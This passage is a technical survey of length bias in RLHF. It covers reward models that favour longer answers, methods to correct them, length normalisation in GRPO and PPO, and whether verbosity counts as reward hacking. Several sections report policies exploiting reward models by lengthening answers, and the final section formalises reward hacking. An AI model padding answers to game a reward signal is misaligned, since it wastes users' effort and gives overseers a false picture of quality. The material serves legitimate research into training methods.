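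In Shen and colleagues' test on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, ordinary PPO made one model's answers 34% longer than before reinforcement learning, while PPO with the corrected reward model made them 14% longer. Human raters gave the corrected version 57.5% of the points against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a point. The method treats whatever a small, noisy network can learn as bias, but that network could just as well learn a simple feature that people have good reason to like. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

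### Newer reward models can penalise padding

Developers have since curated their comparison data to remove the preference for longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models. Four were trained on data curated this way and ranked at or near the top of a leading benchmark. The fifth, DeBERTa, was an older model from 2023.

Their test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two or three times the length without changing the answer, and these verbose versions averaged 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above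 the wrong one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If length had no influence, the two accuracies would be the same.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct solution | Accuracy with verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
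| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% score mostly reflects choosing the longer text. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Padding alone lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 81% to not much better than chance.

This is good evidence that padding a correct answer can now make it lose its lead over a wrong one, but weaker evidence that newer reward models favour short answers. Fein and colleagues verified the original solutions but do not report checking the rewrites, and a small model asked to triple the length of a solution may introduce mistakes or make the argument less clear. Lower scores for those flaws would not be evidence of a length bias. The test also never pads the wrong solution, so it can't directly measure how often padding would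 make a wrong answer outscore a correct one.

Other results in the same study suggest that the four newer models do not prefer brevity in general. When the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each GSM8K question without asking for padding, these models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03). On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the four scored longer responses to the same prompt somewhat higher, while AllenAI-Llama-8B scored them slightly lower. On RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of request, all four models' scores still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47.

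The direction of the bias therefore depends on the text as well as on the reward model. The same reward model can give a padded maths solution a lower score and still give a long reply to a general request a higher one. Fein and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal on GSM8K to overcorrection, but the old and new models differ in size, architecture and data, and they did not train the same model with and without the curation.

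### Changing the comparisons one feature at a time

A balanced dataset still contains pairs of answers that differ in length, content and style at once. Counterfactual pairs are meant to differ in only one feature. If two answers have the same content but different lengths, a large gap between their scores must come from length. If they have the same length but different content, a reward model can rank them correctly only by using the content. Training on both kinds of pair should make length less useful as a shortcut, provided that the rewriting changes nothing else, which the GSM8K test shows is hard to guarantee.

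Singhal and colleagues tried a cruder version that varied whether an answer addressed the question. They paired a prompt's rejected answer with the preferred answer to a different prompt, and trained the reward model to choose the rejected answer because it was on topic. Since preferred answers are slightly longer on average, these extra pairs probably made the shorter answer the correct choice a little more often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack Exchange and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy held steady or improved. The policies trained with these reward models improved less consistently. On WebGPT, answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139 at about the same quality, but on RLCD they became longer than under ordinary PPO and lost more often.

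### Two scores, one of them discarded

Chen and colleagues built the separation into the reward model. ODIN has a single network with two output heads, which produce a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Training works on both at once:

1. The sum $r_Q + r_L$ has to predict people's choices, through the same Bradley–Terry loss as before.
2. A second term pushes the correlation between $r_L$ and the number of tokens towards 1, and the correlation between $r_Q$ and the number of tokens towards 0.
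3. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles to each other, so that they draw on different features of the text.

Reinforcement learning then uses only $r_Q$. The length head lets the model fit the part of people's choices that correlates with length without including it in the quality score.

On the OpenAssistant test set, one measure of rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a blind comparison by eight students, policies trained with ODIN did better than policies of similar length trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

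ODIN still favoured longer answers more than people did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model agreed with 39.3% of their preferences for shorter answers. Since people preferred the longer answer in 66% of these comparisons, ODIN must have chosen it in about 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

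Both findings can be true because ODIN measures the correlation between reward and length across a batch of answers to many different prompts. A reward model can show no correlation over the whole batch and still tend to score the longer of two answers to the same question higher. ODIN also treats any relationship between quality and length as bias, so it may remove some of the reward that a fuller answer deserves.

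### Fitting the shape of the bias

A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token raises the score by the same amount, and ODIN's correlation term also measures only a linear relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to learn the actual shape of the relationship between length and score. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. It then trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. Any part of the score that this network can predict must therefore be related to length.

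In the last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The reward model learns to rank answers correctly while lowering the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The small network then fits whatever relationship remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token large enough to cancel the early slope would therefore subtract more from the scores of long answers than their length had added. The curve also shows that a reward model does not always keep rewarding extra length, so the doubling that Park and colleagues observed need not happen with every reward model.

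Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on dialogues where people had preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. That percentage and the two accuracies approximately determine the last column.

| Reward model (from Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | How often it chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| With length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
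| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

FiMi-RM chose the longer answer about as often as people did, though its overall accuracy was 0.4 points lower than the ordinary reward model's. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to label comparisons and trained a policy on the labels. Answers averaged 174 tokens with FiMi-RM and 254 with the ordinary model. The policy trained with FiMi-RM also won more often against a shared baseline, 62.2% of the time versus 58.6% after adjusting for the judge's preference for length.

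They did not run PPO, which would have given the policy more opportunity to find weaknesses in the reward model. They also question their own target of zero correlation, since people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer and sometimes ask for one. Even a reward model that matches people's choices perfectly will reproduce any bias in those choices.

### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

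All these repairs require training a reward model again. Fein and colleagues correct an existing one. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, $h$, from which its last layer computes the score. They averaged $h$ over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then subtracted from every $h$ its component along $p$:

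$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The last layer computes the score from $h'$, so it can no longer use that direction. With this change, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose ones fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly the level of guessing, because its earlier accuracy had depended on the length cue.

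The method assumes that the bias lies mostly along one direction and that this direction represents the same bias in other kinds of text. The first assumption held fairly well, except in the smallest of the newer models. The second is doubtful, because on RewardBench2 the correction learned from GSM8K strengthened the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44. The model had penalised padded maths solutions, so the correction raised the scores of long answers, which the model already scored highly on RewardBench2.

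The practical gain was also small for the newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K questions, the average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa alone improved by 3.6 points, which accounts for essentially all of the rise. Fein and colleagues also warn that correcting one feature may only shift the bias to a correlated one.

### Letting the preferred length depend on the question

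Requests for an essay get longer answers than requests for a date. If a reward model scores the essays higher, its scores will correlate with length across both kinds of request, even if it ignores length when comparing answers to the same request. Removing the overall correlation would then introduce a penalty on longer essays.

Fein and colleagues found something similar when they tested a correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the relationship between length and score across many prompts. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, all four newer reward models tended to give longer answers to the same prompt lower scores. Training compares a policy's answers to the same prompt with each other, so the correlation within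 a prompt is the one that affects their length.

Another approach, ALBM, varies the correction from one request to the next. Zhao and colleagues describe this method, by Bu and colleagues, as using a prompt analyser to adjust the weighting of the reward. If the analyser wrongly estimated how much detail a request needs, it would give the policy the wrong length target.

### A length term without a reward model

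Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Park and colleagues studied, skips the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, rearranged, expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the policy can learn from the comparisons directly. With no reward model to repair, Park and colleagues put the correction into the objective. They subtracted $\alpha$ per token from the reward and followed the same derivation, which gives this loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

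$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. The new term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training the two logarithms are zero, so every pair in ordinary DPO has the same weight, 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value from the dialogue experiments, a pair has a weight of 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the other, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs where people chose the shorter answer, because a preference for longer answers can't explain those choices.

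With this term, answers stayed close to the length they had before preference training. In GPT-4's evaluations at the same value of $\beta$, quality was slightly better on dialogues and slightly worse on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A developer can also shorten DPO's answers by raising $\beta$, but this keeps the policy close to its starting point in every respect. Adding a length term and keeping $\beta$ low shortens answers while leaving the policy free to change what it writes. When Park and colleagues compared models with equal average lengths, this method had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogues and almost 15% higher on summaries than raising $\beta$. However, the length term penalizes each token by the same amount for every prompt, so it has the weakness of any correction that ignores the question. The models had only 2.8 billion parameters,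 and no human judged their answers.

### When answers grow and reasoning does not

A reasoning model can lengthen its reasoning or its answer, and a learned reward may affect the two very differently. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks. A program or verifier model checked answers to mathematics and science questions. For writing, conversation and other general requests, a reward model scored responses from −5 to 5. The team used no KL penalty.

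Without a length penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to general requests grew rapidly during training, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploiting the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher. They had hoped the policy would learn to reason more before answering.

They responded with two penalties for general requests. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum of 1 when it is 2,048 tokens longer. The second applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. It is 0.00025 for every token in the answer, including the first 1,024, and stays at 1 above 4,096 tokens. The team doubled the sum of the two penalties and subtracted it from the reward.

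For example, a response with 500 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer receives penalties of 0.64 and 0.5, which subtract about 2.3 points from its reward after doubling. Cutting the answer to 1,000 tokens would remove both penalties, but might lower the score from the reward model. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning and leaving the answer alone would reduce the deduction to 1 point. The policy can therefore gain 1.3 points by reasoning for longer, whether or not the extra reasoning improves the answer.

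With the penalties, reasoning and answers grew longer together, but the answers ended up shorter than they did without the penalties. Zeng and colleagues intended this result because they wanted to encourage reasoning. However, since the penalty rewards longer reasoning, the growth is poor evidence that the reasoning helped the model. They compared only length with and without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the answers improved.

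The penalty also failed to control length when the team trained on general requests alone. After about 50 steps, the reasoning and answers suddenly got longer, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. Mixing in questions with checkable answers kept the growth gradual.

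## Why do models rewarded only for correct answers grow longer too?

Models often write far more after reinforcement learning, even when a program scores only their final answers. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect response from 1,039 to 8,206.

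Some of this growth may be useful, but some can come from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In GRPO, the loss is the objective with its sign reversed.

### What dividing by length does

To see how GRPO's length normalisation affects training, consider responses that the current policy has just written, and leave out the KL penalty. Every probability ratio $w_{i,t}$ is then exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient, the direction that raises the objective fastest. A response $y$ of length $L$ with advantage $A$ contributes this to the gradient, apart from a factor $1/G$ that is the same for every response:

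$$\frac{A}{L}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a designer gave each response a score $R$ and trained the policy to raise its average score. Each response would contribute $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which equals the earlier expression when $R = A/L$. Dividing by length therefore gives each response an effective reward of $A/L$, even though the checker doesn't measure length.

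The numbers are simplest without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's average reward, which in a large group is close to the success rate $p$, so the effective reward is $(r-p)/L$. For a problem that the model solves half the time:

| Response | Length in tokens | $r - p$ | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +0.5 | +0.005 |
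| Correct | 1,000 | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

The short response receives ten times the reward of the long one when both are correct, and ten times the penalty when both are wrong, so training favors short responses when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

The effect depends on the success rate $p$. Correct responses make up a share $p$ of the total and each have an advantage of $1-p$, while wrong responses make up a share $1-p$ and each have an advantage of $-p$, so each group has a total weight of $p(1-p)$. This weight is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew eight responses to each problem in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both correct and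 wrong responses. On the other problems, every advantage was zero, so the bias had no effect.

### Longer when wrong, shorter when right

The table doesn't show whether responses grow longer overall. A simple example is a policy that has the same probability $q$ of stopping after every token, so its responses average $1/q$ tokens. Without the division by length, a response of length $L$ and advantage $A$ changes $q$ in proportion to $A(1-qL)$. Penalising a wrong response therefore makes the policy stop later if the response is shorter than average, and sooner if it is longer. When every response gets the same penalty, these changes cancel out on average.

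With the division, the change is proportional to $A(1/L - q)$. Short responses now get more weight, so the changes no longer cancel. Penalizing every response equally makes the policy stop later, while rewarding them all equally makes it stop sooner.

In a real group, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero. The two pressures would still balance if correct and wrong responses had the same lengths and the policy stopped at the same rate in both. But a language model's probability of stopping depends on what it has written so far, so it can learn to keep going when its reasoning looks stuck and to stop soon after reaching a convincing result. The division should therefore mainly make wrong responses longer and correct ones shorter, and the overall average length could rise or fall.

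*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones while Qwen3-1.7B-Base was being trained with GRPO's per-response averaging. This fits the prediction but only weakly supports it, because wrong responses are often longer for other reasons, such as harder problems.

The same division can also make outputs too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that finds objects in crowded images, where a complete output has to be long. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. The division gave the tokens in those outputs extra weight, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

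### The correction, and what it changed

After identifying the bias in GRPO, Liu and colleagues also found it in PPO code. The PPO formula adds up the contributions of a response's tokens without dividing by their number, but all five open-source PPO codebases they checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by response length. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed size. Averaging over a block is harmless when all blocks have the same length, but responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so averaging over them creates a bias.

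Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Their code instead divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. The effective reward is then proportional to $r - p$, which depends only on correctness.

They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, length levelled off without hurting accuracy, and wrong responses on five mathematics benchmarks were substantially shorter than with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length.

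However, length still rose with the reward under Dr. GRPO, so the bias explains only part of the growth. That part is hard to measure from this comparison because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, and one of them, removing the standard deviation, also changes how much weight easy and hard problems get.

### What the bias leaves unexplained

This explanation doesn't fit the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses well. Its correct and wrong responses both became about eight times as long, but the bias should have limited the growth of the correct ones. DeepSeek's published objective for that model also omits the division, so if the code matched the formula, the bias didn't affect that run.

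Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, derived the same effective reward and tested the role of wrong responses. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. GRPO made wrong responses shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew slightly. A simpler method, which raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones, gave the same pattern. When they trained on only the correct responses, correct and wrong responses stayed close in length.

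This suggests that learning from wrong responses drives much of the growth, but it doesn't show that the division is responsible. Samineni and colleagues did not report a run that kept the wrong responses and removed the division. The number of wrong responses also fell during training, and those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which could raise their average length without any bias. Samineni and colleagues also partly blame giving every token in a response the same advantage. That alone creates no preference for length, because it leaves an effective reward of $A$, as derived above.

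Mu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only its wrong responses or only its correct ones, with and without Liu and colleagues' correction for the bias. They then measured how much accuracy each model lost when they cut the token limit from 32,768 to 8,192. A larger loss suggests that the model relies more on long responses. Without the correction, the model trained on wrong responses lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and the one trained on correct responses lost 3.8. With the correction, they lost 4.9 and 3.7 points, so most of the difference remained. Accuracy under a cap is only an indirect measure of length, but the result suggests that the division was not the main reason the two models differed.

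An unbiased update can also lengthen responses when a problem's longer responses are more often correct than its shorter ones, because training on correctness then favours the longer ones. In earlier comparisons, most reasoning models were correct more often in their shorter responses, but those models had already learned to reason at length. A base model that often guesses after a few lines may well gain from writing more. This could explain why length and reward rose together in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though they didn't test it.

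Training on correctness does not always produce long responses in which the model searches, for example by backtracking or checking alternatives. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained several models with PPO. With a reward for correctness alone, they saw this behaviour only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. When they added a reward for writing more steps, it appeared in every model they tried, in both mathematics and programming. The starting model and the task evidently matter as well as the loss.

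### A length theorem for PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that responses grow longer as a by-product of minimising the loss. Their theorem concerns PPO. Let $V_t$ be the second network's prediction of the final reward $r$ before token $t$, in a response of $L$ tokens numbered from zero. The prediction changes by $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ from one token to the next. At the last token, the change is the actual reward minus the last prediction, $R = r - V_{L-1}$.

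PPO usually computes the advantage of a token from all the changes that follow it, giving less weight to distant ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Developers often set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Fatemi and colleagues assume that no change before the last token exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. They then average the loss over the tokens of a response and show that, for a long response and $\lambda$ below 1, it is proportional to

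$$-\frac{R}{L(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where the second term is an error of at most about $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. If the response is wrong and $R$ is negative, the first term is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer. If the response is correct and $R$ is positive, the first term is negative and grows in size as the response gets shorter. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right.

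Fatemi and colleagues illustrated this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and four olympiad problems that it never solved in many attempts. Every response therefore earned the same reward of −0.5. Over the run, responses grew longer while the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem applies only when the error term is small compared with the main term. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a response of 1,000 tokens and $R = -0.5$, the main term is $0.5/(1{,}000 \times 0.05) = 0.01$, and the error can be as large as $20\varepsilon$. The result is therefore guaranteed only if $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next, is no more than 0.0005. A network that reacts at all to a promising or mistaken step would probably exceed this limit.

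That bound assumes the worst case, in which the changes all add up in one direction. If we sum the advantages exactly, most of the intermediate predictions cancel, and the average advantage is

$$\frac{r - V_0 - \lambda A_0}{L(1-\lambda)}$$

Here $V_0$ is the reward the network predicts before the response begins, and $A_0$ is the advantage of the first token. In a long response, $A_0$ is close to zero if the prediction changes little over the first hundred or so tokens. The main requirement is then that the network does not yet predict failure. If it predicts 0 and the reward is −0.5, the numerator is about −0.5. Once it has learned to predict −0.5 throughout, the numerator and the advantage of every token are zero.

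Fatemi and colleagues argue that the network's predictions stay between zero and the true reward, because they start near zero and training penalizes moving away from the previous step's predictions. But the previous step's predictions also move, so the penalty should slow the network's learning without pulling its predictions back to zero. On four problems that always earn −0.5, the network should eventually learn to predict −0.5.

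The loss also falls as the network learns to expect failure, whether or not responses get longer. Length could be rising at the same time for a different reason, so the correlation between loss and length doesn't show that one caused the other.

Another mechanism could still lengthen responses early in such a run. While the network is too optimistic, the last token gets the full prediction error of −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places earlier gets about a third of it, and a token 100 places earlier gets less than 1%. If the last token is the end marker, the update makes stopping less likely. The network's mistaken prediction causes this, because every response to these problems earns −0.5 at any length. A run with a network that already predicted −0.5 would show whether this mechanism was responsible, but Fatemi and colleagues did not report one.

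### Does a lower loss for longer responses show an incentive?

A training update can't reduce the loss by lengthening a response, because the response's length is already fixed when training computes the loss. The update changes only the probabilities of the tokens in that response, and its effect on length depends on the gradient. Fatemi and colleagues compare the loss of responses of different lengths and infer that training favours the length with the lower loss, but the value of the loss can be a poor guide to the update's effect on length.

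In GRPO, the length of a freshly written response affects the gradient of the loss but not its value. The objective adds up $L$ ratios that all equal 1, multiplies the sum by $A$ and divides by $L$, so the response contributes $-A$ to the loss at any length. But the gradient has the weight $A/L$, which favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

The theorem's own case of $\lambda = 1$ has the same problem. The main term of the loss is $-R$, which doesn't depend on $L$, but the gradient can still depend on it. If the network's predictions are constant, every token has the advantage $R$, and averaging over the response gives the gradient a weight of $R/L$. This is the same bias as in GRPO.

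For $\lambda$ below 1, the $L$ in the theorem comes entirely from averaging the loss over the response. Without averaging, the main term would be $-R/(1-\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on length. The theorem therefore results largely from the division by length that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code, and it would not apply in the same form to PPO's original formula.

Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda$ below 1 for a different reason, which is stability. With $\lambda = 1$ on four unsolved problems, the targets for the second network began to grow exponentially around step 100, even though the reward stayed at −0.5. On four partly solvable problems, responses got shorter, but only after many more steps than with $\lambda = 0.95$.

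### The dispute over GRPO

Fatemi et al. also reject Liu et al.'s explanation of the bias in GRPO. Liu et al. say that a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty because its length is in the denominator. Fatemi et al. reply that a longer response also adds terms to the numerator, so one can't judge the effect from the denominator alone.

This is correct about the value of the loss, where the two effects cancel exactly for a fresh response, but it doesn't refute the argument about the gradient. The extra terms in the gradient add up to $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the same expression that appears when a designer trains on correctness without any division. This sum is still multiplied by $1/L$, so Liu and colleagues are right that the effective reward depends on length.

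The two papers also agree more than their dispute suggests. In another theorem, Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of two correct responses with the same advantage. Other things being equal, the shorter response gets the stronger push, because the comparison contains the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. That ratio comes from dividing by response length, the step Liu and colleagues propose to remove.

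Fatemi and colleagues also argue, without relying on the denominator, that GRPO lengthens wrong responses. They prove that making the end marker less likely lowers the loss of a wrong response, and that making it more likely lowers the loss of a correct one. This is true, but it is also true of every other token. An update on a wrong response also lowers the probability of each word that continued the response, which makes stopping earlier more likely. In the simple policy above, penalising an unusually long response made later responses shorter. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their claim that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

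They also object on practical grounds that removing the length from the denominator multiplies the size of the loss by roughly 1,000 to 30,000, far more than removing the standard deviation reduces it. But this matters only if nothing replaces the length. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, which affects every response equally, and a developer can adjust the learning rate to offset any remaining difference in scale.

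### A collapse on unsolvable problems

When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so neither the reward nor the division by length has any effect. Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on four olympiad problems it could not solve. PPO had produced longer responses, but GRPO quickly produced responses of fewer than 80 tokens.

They blame the KL penalty, the only part of the objective still active, and suggest that short responses incur less of it. This explanation is incomplete. Training began with a policy identical to the reference policy, for which the penalty is zero at any length, so something else must have moved the policy first. The usual form of GRPO also averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, so a long response does not automatically incur a larger penalty. The caption to their figure describes a collapse in the minimum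 response length, which does not show how far the typical response shrank.

Something similar happened with problems that were too easy. On eight problems from the MATH dataset, progress stopped once the model solved all of them every time. In a large and varied training set, other problems would usually supply non-zero advantages and hide both effects. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about ordinary training, but they show a risk of training on only a handful of problems. Fatemi and colleagues propose doing so in a later phase, and this risk is one reason they prefer PPO for that phase.

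### How should a loss be averaged?

Work in 2026 has treated the averaging rule as a design choice with drawbacks on each side. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, sums the contributions of all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens in the group. This almost removes the preference for length. Suppose the other 15 responses in a group of 16 total 15,000 tokens. A response of 100 tokens makes the divisor 15,100, and one of 1,000 tokens makes it 16,000. The weight per token differs by about 6% between the two cases, whereas under ordinary GRPO it differs by a factor of ten.

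*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the way the loss is averaged can decide how a model writes. It describes two runs that differed only in the line of code that does this averaging. One drifted towards concise answers, while the other learned to ramble. The guide also notes that long responses dominate the loss when every token has equal weight. This doesn't in itself favour length, because a long wrong response then receives its full penalty too.

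The drawback of weighting tokens equally is that updates become noisier. A long response contributes more terms, so the size of the update varies more from one sample to the next. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that lowers the gradient's bias but raises its variance.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem. If wrong responses are longer than correct ones, averaging over all tokens gives the wrong ones more total weight. In the paper's runs, this kept the loss well above zero, whereas per-response averaging kept it close to zero. By the derivation above, this imbalance, which the paper calls a bias, does not change what training favours on average, because raising the expected number of correct answers requires giving each long wrong response its full weight. But each update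 uses only a small sample of responses, so the imbalance could make training less stable.

Their alternative averages separately over the tokens of all correct responses in a group and the tokens of all wrong ones, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each set. Because responses in the same set share a divisor, the rule gives little advantage to short correct responses or long wrong ones.

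Huang and colleagues trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the four resulting runs for each rule, on six benchmarks of mathematics and programming:

| Averaging rule | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across responses (GRPO) | 41.9% | 39.3% |
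| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Over correct and wrong responses separately | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The best accuracies hardly differ between the rules. The drop from best to final accuracy differs more, and it was largest for the rule that averages over all tokens. This supports the concern about stability, although gaps of one or two points over four runs could be partly chance.

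Huang and colleagues also suggest when to use each of the two older rules. They expect averaging over all tokens to work better when lengths vary a lot and the gap between correct and wrong responses is small, and per-response averaging to work better in the opposite case. The larger model fit the first case and the smaller model the second. The results match this expectation only loosely. On one of the two training sets, the larger model finished higher with per-response averaging (34.5%) than with averaging over all tokens (33.6%). Huang and colleagues judged the rules by accuracy and stability, so their results don't show which one produces the most concise model.

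A developer who fixes the averaging can also bring back a length incentive elsewhere in the loss. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens but gives different tokens in a wrong response different advantages. A stronger model finds the first mistake, and the penalty applies only from that point on. The method allows a bonus for the earlier tokens, but Han and colleagues set it to zero to avoid what they call length hacking. A bonus for every token before the first mistake would reward the model for delaying the mistake. For similar reasons, they treat a response that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token.

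## Is verbosity a case of reward hacking?

Only some verbosity is reward hacking. If a reward model scores a padded answer above the same answer without the padding, a policy can earn more reward by writing worse answers, and almost any definition of reward hacking covers that. A program that checks only the final answer gives no points for padding, but a policy trained with one can still become verbose. Researchers disagree about whether this is reward hacking, partly because they define the term differently and partly because they explain the increase in length differently.

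### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of a policy's responses and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for their average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

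Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. Both inequalities are strict, so a change that lowers the true value without changing the proxy reward is not hacking.

Applying this to length requires a penalty for tokens. Suppose the designer values a policy at its accuracy minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens of average length, while the proxy reward is accuracy alone. This penalty is large, since 1,000 tokens offset ten percentage points of accuracy, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

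| Policy | Accuracy (proxy reward) | Average length in tokens | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2,000 | 0.60 |
| B | 81% | 8,000 | 0.01 |
| C | 80% | 8,000 | 0.00 |

B earns more proxy reward than A but has almost no true value left, so moving from A to B is hacking. A and C earn the same proxy reward, so the reward doesn't favour a move from A to C. If something in the loss moves the policy to C anyway, the designer loses slightly more true value than with B, but the move doesn't meet the definition of hacking.

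Whether B counts as reward hacking depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a shorter response. B uses 6,000 extra tokens to gain one point of accuracy, which is worthwhile if saving 1,000 tokens is worth less than about 0.17 points to the user. A mathematician checking a proof might accept that trade, but a user who wants a quick unit conversion would not.

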